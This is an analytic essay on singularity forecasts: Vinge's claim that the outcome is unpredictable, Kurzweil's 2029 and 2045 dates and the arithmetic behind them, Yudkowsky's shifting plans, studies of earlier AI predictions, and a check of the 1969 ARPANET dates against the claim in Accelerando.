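The version of the premise that Yampolskiy proves is therefore too weak to support an opaque wall. Chess also gives a reason to think the stronger version is false. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagined Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell their levels of skill apart. To predict a move, he could only look for the best one he could find, so he would make the same guess for either player. He still expected Kasparov to win, because he believed Kasparov was the stronger player.

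Arbital has a neater version, with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. If there are twenty and you have no idea, each gets 5%. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using your percentages. Your forecast of the next move is now the same for both opponents, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to play little better than chance. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, your prospects have got worse, because it has probably found something you missed. The same surprise from RandomBlue improves your prospects, because the move is probably just bad.

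So you can predict the outcome of a game without knowing how the player will reach it. The stronger a chess program is, the surer you are of the result and the less sure of its next move. But you can predict the result because you also know that the player is trying to win. If you learned that Kasparov had decided to let his young niece win, you would predict his loss just as confidently. If you know only that a player is skilled, you know they will probably get what they want, but not what that is.

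This makes ignorance of a superintelligence's ends much more serious than ignorance of its means. Bostrom was fairly hopeful about the ends when he commented on Vinge in 1998. He argued that people would create the superintelligence, or might even become it, so they should be able to influence its values, which would determine what the world looked like. He thought one could arguably predict the world after the singularity by working out what the superintelligence's creators would value. This depends on the creators giving the machine the values they intend, and he allowed that they might make a serious mistake. If they did, a forecaster would know that the superintelligence was going to achieve its goals, but not what those goals were.

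Even then, some predictions might be possible, because very different goals may call for the same means. Arbital suggests that if explorers found a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Bostrom made a bolder prediction along these lines, that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This prediction is definite, but a machine that wanted to solve one hard puzzle and then switch itself off would have no reason to spread. Mitchell Porter, another commentator, later announced that he had settled the main questions about the singularity by flipping a coin, with the results that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible to human beings and would not expand in all directions at nearly the speed of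 light.

Chess is also easier to predict than the world, because the rules fix which moves are possible and both players know them. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, noted that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. A superintelligence acting in the world might use facts that nobody else has discovered, and do things that people wouldn't recognise as moves. People could correctly forecast that it will get its way and still know very little about how they would be living afterwards.

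### What the expectation rules out

The strong form of Vinge's claim is that nothing beyond the singularity can be known. One true and informative prediction, made beforehand for good reasons, would refute it, and the limits from physics already come close to doing so. Vinge didn't keep to the claim either. He wrote in 1993 that the post-human world would have plenty of uses for machines about as intelligent as people, and that some of these machines would do nothing but signal processing and be more like whales than humans. He would no doubt have called this speculation, but there is no point in speculating if every guess is as good as any other.

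The mild form, that the coming advances will be less understandable than earlier ones, rules out less. Because it is a comparison, someone could in principle test it after the event by checking whether forecasts made beforehand did worse than older forecasts had done over similar periods.

In Transpolitica's article, David Wood uses a grimmer example than chess to argue that great confidence and great ignorance can go together. A terrorist has connected a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when the bomb will go off or what legislators will do, but everyone can predict devastation and anguished arguments on social media. Wood is right, but people are confident about the bomb because they know what nuclear bombs do. For superintelligence, the nearest thing to such knowledge is Vinge's comparison with the rise of humankind among the animals, which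 is a single and not very close precedent.

Unpredictability also doesn't make a change more likely to be large. A coin toss is unpredictable, but it usually changes nothing. If Vinge had good grounds for expecting a profound change, they came from his first two premises, that greater minds will exist and will be in charge. His third premise adds only that we won't be able to predict the details.

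Most of the evidence Vinge proposed to watch for bears on the first premise. If single neurons do far more computing than people generally assumed, he wrote in 1993, computer hardware might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Engineers would then fail to automate the design of better machines, so hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would probably see this as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. If the singularity was coming, he expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs and new ideas to spread faster. In the 1960s, a radical idea in science fiction had taken decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

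He added a more specific sign in 1998. He imagined a law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Every tenfold increase in power would bring the same fixed improvement, and attempts to build anything very complex would keep failing. If programmers went on writing deterministic software by the usual engineering methods, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods, more like biology, and people came to describe the most powerful systems in terms suited to animals, he would bet on the singularity. The second description fits today's leading AI systems fairly well, since engineers train them on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and often can't say why a system gave a particular answer.

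All these signs concern whether greater minds are on the way, so none would help to show whether people can describe the singularity in advance. Vinge divided the future into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and a third case in which the singularity "doesn't happen (or is not recognizable)", and he thought people might take a superhuman creation for just another force of nature. If a singularity can pass unrecognised, the people living through it can't distinguish it by observation from the case in which nothing happened, and the claim that there has been one loses most of its content.

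### Acting on it

In his 1998 comment, Bostrom pointed out that anyone who really believed the strong claim would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they couldn't anticipate how anything they did now would affect the world after it. Clemmensen, for example, had offered his definition while arguing that people should bring the singularity about before anyone learned to design "evil goo", meaning malicious self-copying machines. That plan is sensible only if the world will be safer from goo after the singularity than before it, and by his own definition he couldn't predict that.

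People who hold the mild claim are in a better position because they can plan for several scenarios, as Vinge recommended. On 15 September 1998 he ranked his own, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very hard takeoff first, followed by a future in which people never learn to manage complex software and so no singularity occurs. He also told Hanson that if the takeoff turned out to be soft, thinking about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death", so he can hardly have thought it useless.

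In the *Principles* of 2000, Yudkowsky thought that people's different ideas of the singularity should make surprisingly little difference to how they act. He thought this applied even to people who refuse to predict anything beyond it because they believe we are no more able to do so than a dog, a Neanderthal or a nineteenth-century human.

This works even if people disagree about what will follow the singularity, as long as they agree that it is better than the alternatives and that the same actions make it more likely. But someone who predicts nothing about what will follow has no grounds for thinking it will be good. They can only argue that going without the singularity would be worse, as a dying patient might reasonably take an untested drug. Yudkowsky believed something like this in 2000, when he thought the likely alternative was a superweapon.

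His argument also fails if the outcome depends on how people build the machine. Someone who expects any design to bring prosperity should hurry, but someone who thinks the design could lead to either paradise or extinction should take the time to get it right, and might well want everyone else to slow down. Yudkowsky's own conduct is the best evidence against his claim. When he went from thinking the event would probably rescue humanity to thinking it would probably cause extinction, he stopped trying to bring it about and began campaigning for laws to prevent it.

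## Predicting a stated outcome by a stated year

Unlike Vinge, Kurzweil gives a single year for the singularity and describes the result in detail, predicting that people will merge with their machines. This commits him to an outcome, a mechanism that will produce it, a date, and some observation that would prove him wrong. A forecast needs to state a mechanism so that people can check progress before the date arrives, and an outcome so that they can tell afterward whether it was right.

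Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, defined a prediction more broadly, as anything that narrows what we expect of the future, even if it has no date. Someone who learns that perpetual motion machines are impossible, for example, has learned something about every future year. But they wanted to reduce predictions to a form that somebody could verify, and they thought Kurzweil's prediction that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029" was already in that form. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's forecast of an "Omega point" in 2040 needed more work, because a reader first had to find out what would count as one.

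### Human-level machines by 2029

In the Turing test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges can't tell which is which. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that a machine would pass by 2029, and he has repeated the date ever since. Even this prediction needs extra rules, because Alan Turing didn't specify how to run the test. Kurzweil has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. He explains in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that they wrote their own rules, which he considers much harder than other versions.

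Kurzweil points out that a machine that instantly solved any mathematical problem would reveal that it wasn't human, so it has to hide some of its abilities to pass the test. He therefore expects the first machine that passes to be far better than the best humans in most fields. On that view, 2029 is a late date for human-level intelligence, and a machine could fail the test because it didn't hide its speed well enough.

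### The calculation behind 2045

Kurzweil's date for the singularity comes from a calculation in his 2005 book about how much computing power people will be able to buy. The research group AI Impacts reconstructed it in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. With the intermediate arithmetic filled in, it runs:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000. So each year it will add about 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second.
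3. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. Each year's new machines will then provide 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil expected that by the early 2030s the machines built in a single year would match the intelligence of the whole human race. He dated the singularity later, when a year's new machines would have a billion times as much, because he thought the earlier level would not expand our intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts saw no reason why the disruption should wait for the higher level, though it might serve as an upper limit, a point by which something drastic ought to have happened. The choice of level shifts the forecast by more than ten years.

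The calculation also leaves out software. Kurzweil agreed elsewhere in the book that hardware was not enough, and expected the software to come from studying the brain. He wrote that scanners were doubling their resolution every year and that researchers were quickly turning the scans into working models. But he never compared this progress with the progress in hardware, so it was unclear whether the software would be ready in time. Armstrong and Sotala similarly criticized many "Moore's law hence AI" forecasts. They argued that new insights are harder to predict than steady work by many engineers, so anyone who extrapolates from hardware has to show that no new insight is needed.

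Kurzweil was closer on when the software would arrive than on how engineers would build it. They built today's leading systems by training large networks on data, without copying a scanned brain. Kurzweil can fairly reply that these networks recreate some powers of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles abstract thought.

His own later figures cast further doubt on 2045. In 2024 he wrote that computing power per dollar was doubling about every sixteen months, and that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second takes about thirty doublings, or forty years at that rate, so the machines he expected in the mid-2040s would arrive in the early 2070s. If the world spent ten times as much on computing, the wait would shorten by less than five years. He allowed that output in the early 2030s might be a thousand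 times higher than in the second step, but the remaining increase would still take about 27 years. Keeping to the original schedule would require computing power per dollar to double about every five months from the early 2030s.

The calculation that produced the 2045 date no longer supports it. Something drastic could still happen by then, since better software could make up for slower hardware.

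### Merging with machines

Kurzweil expects the singularity to change people as well as computers. He writes that in the 2030s we will connect the upper layers of our brains to computers in the cloud. He expects the added part to soon have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and to have extended our minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. In *The Singularity is Near*, he said that we would live as long as we wanted, which he distinguished from living forever. He also said that by the end of the century the nonbiological part of our intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided human mind.

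The 2024 book keeps the dates 2029 and "around 2045" and the prediction of a merger, but it measures the event differently. In 2005 Kurzweil compared the machine intelligence produced in a year with the intelligence of the whole human race. His new measure is how much more intelligent people themselves will become. In a set of questions and answers about the earlier book, he gave a third criterion, that technical progress would be too fast for unenhanced humans to follow. The three criteria might be met decades apart. A world full of superhuman machines could meet the first and third even if nobody had merged with them.

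The 2029 milestone has also become less precise. *The Singularity Is Nearer by Ray Kurzweil*, a review on LessWrong, describes it as the arrival of AGI, which is a broader claim than passing a conversation test and has no agreed rules. At a San Francisco conference in April 2026, Kurzweil conceded that the definition of AGI may be vague but said that AGI would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest, according to a Korean newspaper report by 이 (2026), *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*.

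Kurzweil has had chances to bring his dates forward but has kept them. When asked about them on Science Friday, an American radio programme, after his 2024 book, he said that machines would probably pass the Turing test before 2029, but that he saw no reason to change that prediction and was sticking with 2045. *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, a review in Nautilus, interpreted the book as placing the singularity some time in the 2040s. In September 2026, *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news item on itmania.hu, reported that he still predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a millionfold gain in intelligence by 2045.

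In 2016 he said that from about 2029 medical progress would add a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, but he now gives 2032, as 이 reports. He says that people currently get back about four months for every year they live, and that by 2032 they will get back the whole year. He also said that deaths from ageing would disappear after that, which doesn't follow, because if the average gain is a year per year, some people will gain less and die. He expects that in the 2030s it will become hard to tell whether a thought came from one's brain or from the AI, and that later in the decade AI will enter the brain without surgery. His next book, due in 2029, has a title that means roughly "AGI Is Here!".

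By November 2026 Kurzweil was describing the merger as a continuation of what people have always done. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he says that humans built these machines, so using them to think is "a way of us expanding who we are". The same article quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider's objection that after too many changes the person who remains may not be you. If she is right, Kurzweil's outcome could fail even if every measurement came out as he predicted. Minds a million times more powerful might exist in 2045 and remember having been us, but we would have died instead of merging with the machines. No test of the machines could show which had happened, so part of even this detailed prediction cannot be checked.

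### How the dates have fared

Kurzweil's first date, 2029, is still three years away in December 2026, but it no longer looks rash. In a 2018 survey, AI experts put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060, and when Kurzweil was drafting his 2024 book, forecasters on the website Metaculus mostly expected it in the 2040s or 2050s. By May 2022 their consensus was 2029. It later moved to as early as 2026, and Kurzweil noted that this made his own forecast one of the later ones. The forecasters could all be wrong, but anyone who in 1999 dismissed 2029 as absurdly early now has to explain why so many people have since predicted a similar date.

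Experts have also underestimated progress. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI researcher at MIT, said that describing the content of an image would be one of the hardest things for a machine to do, and put it at least two decades away. The next month, Google presented a system that could do it. Kurzweil uses this example to show that people see a task as uniquely human until a machine does it, and as unimpressive afterwards. This makes milestones such as AGI harder to judge, because people may raise the standard as machines approach it.

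Kurzweil's record on smaller predictions is mixed. Nine volunteers judged 42% of the 2009 predictions in his 1999 book to be true or weakly true, while a review he commissioned credited him with 127 out of 147. The book's predictions for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that a later group of assessors judged 12% true, another 12% weakly true, and 67% false or weakly false. His predictions about virtual reality failed repeatedly. For example, he expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images projected into the eye, so convincing that people could be fooled about who was in the room. He has generally been better at predicting what computers would be able to do than what people would want to do with them, which is a better sign for his 2029 prediction than for the merger.

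Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within thirty years for the last thirty years, so the deadline kept moving. Vinge based his range largely on hardware. It is close to the forecast of most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, who expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032.

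Vinge was right that nobody would build a superhuman intelligence before 2005. His later limit, 2030, is four years away, but it may be hard to agree on whether the event has happened by then. One of his four routes was for people and computers to work together so closely that the users counted as superhuman, and he thought that in 1993 someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. If that counts as superhuman, the event happened before 2005. He also wrote that within thirty years we would have "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence. That deadline passed in 2023, but if someone creates such an intelligence in 2029 on computers much like those of 2023, people could argue that the means existed in time.

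In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to redesign itself again. He set a target of 2010 and preferred 2005, and both dates have passed. Volunteers would write the core software, businesses would pay for its development because it made programming cheaper, and a non-profit institute would then run the finished program on rented supercomputers.

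Yudkowsky missed his 2010 target, but he had set it as a deadline rather than a forecast. He wanted to beat a superweapon he feared, which he thought nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, might soon make possible. He wrote that he was "not projecting the course of the future, but describing how to change it", and that 2010 was "not the most likely date". Armstrong and Sotala treat a plan as a conditional prediction that someone who carries it out will succeed. Nobody carried out Yudkowsky's plan, since he dropped the open-source project and the proposed industry almost as soon as he had founded his institute in 2000. The superweapon did not arrive by 2010 either, so the reason for the deadline also turned out to be wrong.

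Yudkowsky was wrong about the date, the method and the danger, but he was right about an undated part of the plan. He thought AI was naturally suited to working with source code, and that it would be useful as a programmer's assistant before it replaced human experts. AI systems now do hours of programming work at a time.

### Ninety-five earlier predictions

People have been predicting when AI will arrive since the 1950s. For their 2012 study, Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year for human-level AI, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. The years varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common.

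Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular jokes about forecasters. The first, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. The evidence doesn't support this. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second joke is that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

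That conclusion rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column Armstrong and Sotala had used to identify experts recorded how each person had reached the prediction. "Expert authority" in that column meant roughly that the forecaster had relied on expert intuition without giving further reasons. Kurzweil and Good appeared in both groups, so the study partly compared people with themselves. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

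Armstrong then regrouped the forecasters and found that 54% of predictions by people working on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everybody else. The groups are small, but their results differ. So the second joke seems partly true, especially of futurists and people working on AGI, but the study did not show that expertise is useless.

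By Armstrong's method, Vinge's range becomes 2017, which was 24 years ahead when he gave it and so falls in the usual cluster. Kurzweil's 2029 was thirty years ahead in 1999 and is three years ahead now. Whatever other faults his dates have, he has not pushed them back. The study is now old, but the run of failed forecasts shows that a confident expert's date twenty years off was never much evidence by itself, though it doesn't show that the next forecast will fail.

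### Who gives an outcome and who gives a date

All four say that minds greater than ours would cause the break. Some also say what will then happen to people, and some say when the break will come.

| | Forecasts a date | Forecasts no date |
|---|---|---|
| **Says what will happen to people** | Kurzweil: they merge with machines, around 2045 | Yudkowsky in 2025: they all die, if anyone builds superhuman AI |
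| **Leaves it open** | Vinge: 2005 to 2030; Good: probably before the end of the twentieth century | Yudkowsky in 1999: the AI decides what to do next; 2010 is only a target |

Good belongs with Vinge because he expected an "unimaginable" transformation. Yudkowsky appears twice because he changed his mind. The title of his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an outcome and a condition but no year. Kurzweil's placement slightly overstates how definite his prediction is, since he admits that we can't say with confidence what life will be like after the singularity. He also allows that we may fail to meet the dangers on the way, which would put our survival in question, so he predicts the merger only if things go well.

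Knowing that someone is a singularitarian reveals very little about what they expect or when. Kurzweil calls himself a singularitarian and describes the outcome in detail, including how thoughts will reach us from the cloud. Yudkowsky wrote the activists' definition of the word when he was leaving the outcome for a machine to decide, and he became definite about the outcome only after he had turned against the event. Vinge believed in the singularity but didn't sound like a campaigner for it, admitting that he would sometimes have been more comfortable regarding it from a thousand years away.

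### The price of detail

Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 will come true only if machines reach human level, engineers find a safe way to connect them to brains, large numbers of people accept being connected, and the connection makes those people about a million times more intelligent. Even if each step has a generous 80% chance of happening by 2045, given the steps before it, the chance of all four is about 41%. A prediction of only the first step is more likely to be right. So is a prediction that 2045 will be very different from today, but it is too vague to be very informative.

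The same arithmetic explains why Kurzweil's scores vary so much. One reader, who counted a prediction as right only if every part of it was, gave him 10–20% and said the score would have been higher if he had marked each sentence separately. A more lenient assessor had given him over 50%. The essay *Futurist predictions* puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 7% and complains that he rounds facts up in his own favour. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a post about his 2009 forecasts, suggested that vagueness was partly responsible, because charitable readers will find a vague prediction basically true and uncharitable ones won't. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* makes the same complaint in its title. Kurzweil gives enough detail to be wrong often, but words some of it so loosely that the result can be disputed.

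Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by dating each claim separately. Kurzweil could win his 2029 bet even if nobody ever connects a brain to the cloud, and the failure of the second prediction shouldn't count against the first. Vinge did something similar when he dated the arrival of superhuman intelligence without predicting what would follow. His date is still hard to check because he never said exactly what would count as superhuman. Many current forecasters try to avoid this by defining their milestones in advance.

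Suppose that by 2045 machines do nearly all scientific research and diseases that kill people today are curable, but everyone still has an ordinary brain because few people wanted anything else. Kurzweil could say that the singularity had come on time, accurately quoting his 2005 description of it as "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". A critic could cite him just as accurately to argue that it had not come, because he had also said that people would merge with machines.

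## The first internet packet and other dates in the past

A past date for the singularity should be easier to check than Kurzweil's disputed date of 2045, because people can look up what happened. In *Accelerando*, Pierre puts the singularity at eleven in the morning, US eastern time, on 6 June 1969. He says that the first internet packets travelled then, but historical records show that this is wrong. He also says that nobody could have predicted the later world from anything that came before. This second claim is harder to check, but it matters more because it is his reason for calling the moment a singularity.

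### Where the machines were in June 1969

The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for the ARPANET, which connected large computers at research sites across the United States. BBN (Bolt Beranek and Newman), the engineering company that built the IMPs, explains in its history of the project how the network carried messages. Each site's main computer, or host, passed a message to the smaller IMP beside it. The IMP cut the message into packets and sent them over leased telephone lines from IMP to IMP. The last IMP reassembled the message and passed it to the host at the other end.

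BBN started work on 2 January 1969. In its progress report for the first three months, BBN (1969) expected to install the first machines in the autumn. The first IMP reached the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) on 30 August, according to *Looking Back at the ARPANET Effort Decades Later* (1995) by Dave Walden, one of the programmers. That was slightly earlier than BBN had expected and twelve weeks after Pierre's singularity.

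Leonard Kleinrock, the professor in charge at UCLA, recalls in History of Computer Communications that packets were moving back and forth within about a day. Because there was only one IMP, those packets can only have gone between it and its own host.

The second IMP went to the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in early October. In 2022 the historian Thomas Haigh asked an email list of computing historians when the two machines first exchanged data. The discussion, SIGCIS's *Unhinged old newspaper reports lead to interesting ARPANET "first message" question*, produced three dates. A company press release gives 1 October, and a memoir by Leo Beranek, one of BBN's founders, gives 3 October. According to an article in Harvard Magazine, the BBN engineer Ben Barker sent the first message on 6 October. Brian Carpenter, another list member, then found a BBN report from the time, which records that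 BBN delivered the SRI machine on 6 October and had it working in one day. This report is better evidence than recollections from decades later, so the first link probably dates from 6 or 7 October.

Carpenter also found that BBN had connected two or three IMPs in its own building and tested them as small networks, which supports Pierre's account a little. The building was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which would explain why Pierre uses eastern time for an event that most histories place in California. But BBN reported these tests for the quarter that began on 1 July. Unless someone ran an unrecorded test earlier, the packets that best fit Pierre's description travelled at least 25 days after his date.

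The best-known candidate for the internet's birthday is 29 October. Kleinrock's *The Day the Infant Internet Uttered its First Words* reproduces the UCLA log, which records a message from one host to another at 10.30 that night. Charley Kline, a student programmer, was trying to log in to the SRI computer. The system crashed after he sent the "l" and the "o", and he succeeded about an hour later. In Pierre's time zone, it was already 30 October.

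Kleinrock told The Register (2009) that the internet began on 2 September, when his team connected the first host to the first IMP. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on November 21st* commemorates the day the first link went into service. Haigh thought it was "almost a philosophical question" whether the network began when two IMPs exchanged characters or when two hosts did. He suspected that people's answers depended on whether they had built the IMPs, like Barker, or used the network, like Kleinrock.

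### The wrong protocol

Pierre is also wrong about what the packets were. He says they were "network control protocol packets" that went from one IMP to another, but the Network Control Protocol (NCP) covered only traffic between hosts. *The Network Control Program* (Kelley, Balocca and Kravitz, 1978) describes separate rules for traffic between two IMPs, between an IMP and its host, and between two hosts.

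NCP did not exist in 1969. *Interface Message Processors for the ARPA Computer Network* (Heart, 1970) reported in January 1970 that BBN had connected the first four sites. It called the attempts to agree on rules for the hosts "informal" and described an "urgent need" for more work. The graduate students writing the rules had a provisional version by that summer, according to *A Brief History of the Future* (2013). Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, several of whom had helped to build the network, say in *A Brief History of the Internet* (1999) that the students finished NCP in December 1970 and that the sites installed it during 1971 and 1972.

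In the strict sense, an internet connects separate networks, and NCP couldn't do that. It had no way to address a machine outside the ARPANET, because its designers had assumed that there would be no other network. Today's internet uses a different set of rules, TCP/IP. *NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) dates the start of work on TCP/IP to 1973, and Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published their design in 1974. When Postel wrote his plan in November 1981, several hosts were already using TCP/IP, at least one of them exclusively. The ARPANET stopped using NCP on 1 January 1983. Leiner and colleagues recall that the change went surprisingly smoothly.

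The first TCP/IP packet is therefore a different event from both Pierre's packet and the general switch to TCP/IP, which came years later. The table shows how well each event fits his description.

| Event | Date | Packets between IMPs | Used NCP | Connected separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBN's laboratory tests | July to September 1969 | Yes | No | No |
| First link from UCLA to SRI | Early October 1969 | Yes | No | No |
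| First message between hosts | 29 October 1969 | Yes | No | No |
| Sites install NCP | 1971 to 1972 | Yes | Yes | No |
| ARPANET switches to TCP/IP | 1 January 1983 | Yes | No | Yes |

These mistakes barely affect Pierre's argument. He is nineteen and drinking sangria, and Stross may have meant him to get the details wrong. If someone showed him the records, he could move the singularity to October and change nothing else. But he could just as easily move it back to 1965 or 1966 (accounts differ), when researchers connected a computer in Massachusetts to one in California by telephone line, without any IMPs. The earlier date fits if what mattered was that distant computers exchanged data. Pierre can choose between these dates only if he knows what made the event a singularity, and he mentions only that nobody could have predicted what followed.

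### Could anyone have predicted the internet?

Some people did predict parts of the internet. In August 1962, J. C. R. Licklider, who was about to take charge of the agency's computer research, wrote a series of memos about a "Galactic Network" of computers around the world that would let everyone quickly reach data and programs at any site. Live Science's *First computer to computer message lays the foundation for the internet* reports that Paul Baran, who designed packet networks in the early 1960s, expected people to shop from home on their televisions by 2000.

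The best counterexample to Pierre is "The Computer as a Communication Device", an article Licklider and Robert Taylor published in April 1968. They thought that within a few years people would communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face, and that people online would form communities based on common interests rather than common location. They also thought the effect on society would depend on whether being online was a privilege or a right, a question people were still arguing about thirty years later.

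This is only a partial counterexample. Taylor ran the office that was paying for the ARPANET, so he and Licklider were partly describing their own plans. They also expected life online to be happier, which has not been true for everyone. Their magazine article, though perceptive, leaves out most of what billions of people now do on the internet.

Other people close to the project foresaw less. In July 1969 Kleinrock predicted that computer services would reach homes and offices the way electricity and telephones did. In an article for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, he counted this as a success but admitted that he had not foreseen social networking. Licklider and Taylor had described something like it in 1968.

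The network's builders also misjudged how people would use it, which supports Pierre. They wanted it largely for sharing expensive computers. Email arrived on the network in 1972 and remained its largest use for over a decade. The designers of NCP assumed that the ARPANET would be the only network and didn't even foresee the internet.

A few well-placed people predicted the broad outline, and nobody predicted most of the details, but the same was true in 1968 and 1970. Nobody could have described the world of 2026 on either 5 June or 7 June 1969. For Pierre's date to be special, something must have changed between those two days. The history of email suggests that knowing about the packet did not let people see much further ahead. The packet did contribute to the changes that nobody foresaw, but so did Licklider's memos, the earlier telephone link and the decision to pay for the IMPs. Pierre's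 test gives him no reason to prefer the packet to any of these.

### Farming, writing and steam engines

Much older events also pass the test. lethargic_man, a blogger who reviewed *Accelerando* in 2005, quoted the bar scene and suggested two. One was the invention of writing in Sumer and Egypt in about 3100 BCE, within a century or two of the wheel and bronze. The other was the invention of agriculture and cities, roughly ten thousand years ago. Progress was much faster after each. People who lived before writing left no written record of what they expected, but they probably didn't foresee the societies that followed.

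Such examples lead to an argument against Pierre's idea of the singularity:

1. An event is a singularity if nobody beforehand could have predicted the world that followed.
2. Farming, writing and the industrial revolution all meet this condition.
3. So the condition doesn't pick out a single event.
4. The singularity is supposed to be a single event.
5. So the condition doesn't define the singularity.

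The argument works, but it shows only that unpredictability is not enough to define a singularity. Showing that the whole concept is empty would also require ruling out every better definition. Defenders can therefore replace the condition in the first premise with a stricter one, or reject the fourth premise and accept that there have been several singularities. Some writers instead argue that one of the examples was the real singularity.

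### Over by 1918

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued for the industrial revolution. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a title that borrows the physicists' term for the region of space and time that could have affected us, he wrote that the singularity had already happened and "was over by the close of 1918". He went through a list of things that people expect from it and ticked each one:

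- Technology grew exponentially, but in ways that even geniuses could not extrapolate very far.
- Human life changed profoundly, including our surroundings, minds and societies.
- The old limits of space and time disappeared.
- People embraced a fusion of humanity and machines.
- Vast, inhuman systems arose that process information and exercise control.
- These systems drove relentlessly to expand.

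Shalizi called this a "semi-crank pet notion", but it is a better argument than Pierre's. An event has to meet six conditions instead of one, and farming and writing don't meet all of them, since neither joined people to machines. He also dates the singularity to what historians call the long nineteenth century, rather than to a single morning.

The weakest part is his substitute for superintelligence, the inhuman systems of markets and modern bureaucracies. He thinks these treat people like "straw dogs", even the people who work within them, but he also says that they "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". That may not conflict with von Neumann's idea of the singularity, which concerned the pace of technology, but Vinge's required superhuman minds.

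The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson dated the singularity later and argued that "We missed it". He thought technology had followed an S-shaped curve that began to rise about 500 years ago with printing and the European discovery of the Americas. In his account, the curve steepened slowly until the 1850s, shot up around 1900 and is now levelling off. Bisson's singularity is an inflexion point in terms of Sandberg's list, the time when change is fastest. On this view, people who expect another singularity have misread the top of the curve.

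Bisson's evidence is his mother's life. She grew up in a small town in Kentucky, an overnight steamboat trip from the nearest city, which the family visited once a year, when they sold their tobacco. She knew of the singer Enrico Caruso from the newspaper, which came by boat once a week, and later heard his voice on a record. The telephone, the radio, a car and television followed, and she flew to New York in three hours for her son's wedding. Near the end of her life, when her mind often wandered back to childhood, Bisson took her for a drive on the brightly lit road around her home town. She looked around, delighted, and asked, "What happened here?"

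Bisson thought that people born later had experienced nothing comparable and would die in the world they were born into. He regarded the Saturn V rocket as a refinement of the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and the internet as a refinement of the telephone and television. Pierre and Bisson both put the singularity in the past, but Pierre's singularity is, for Bisson, only a late improvement.

Bisson's test is whether people die in a world that they wouldn't have recognised as children. The test is vague but useful, because we can apply it to other lifetimes. It probably rules out the adoption of farming, which took many generations in most places. His claim that the curve has flattened is less convincing. He relied partly on the idea that computers will never tell us anything we haven't told them to tell us. AI systems now find things that nobody told them, so this is a poor reason to think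 that the present generation won't see a similar change.

A reply to Shalizi in The New Atlantis also applies to Bisson. The writer admired Shalizi's post but argued that a singularity can't be the one its worshippers hope for if it can pass unnoticed or if people can debate whether it has happened. The writer concluded that "the unrecognized eschaton is no eschaton at all", using the theologians' word for the final event of history.

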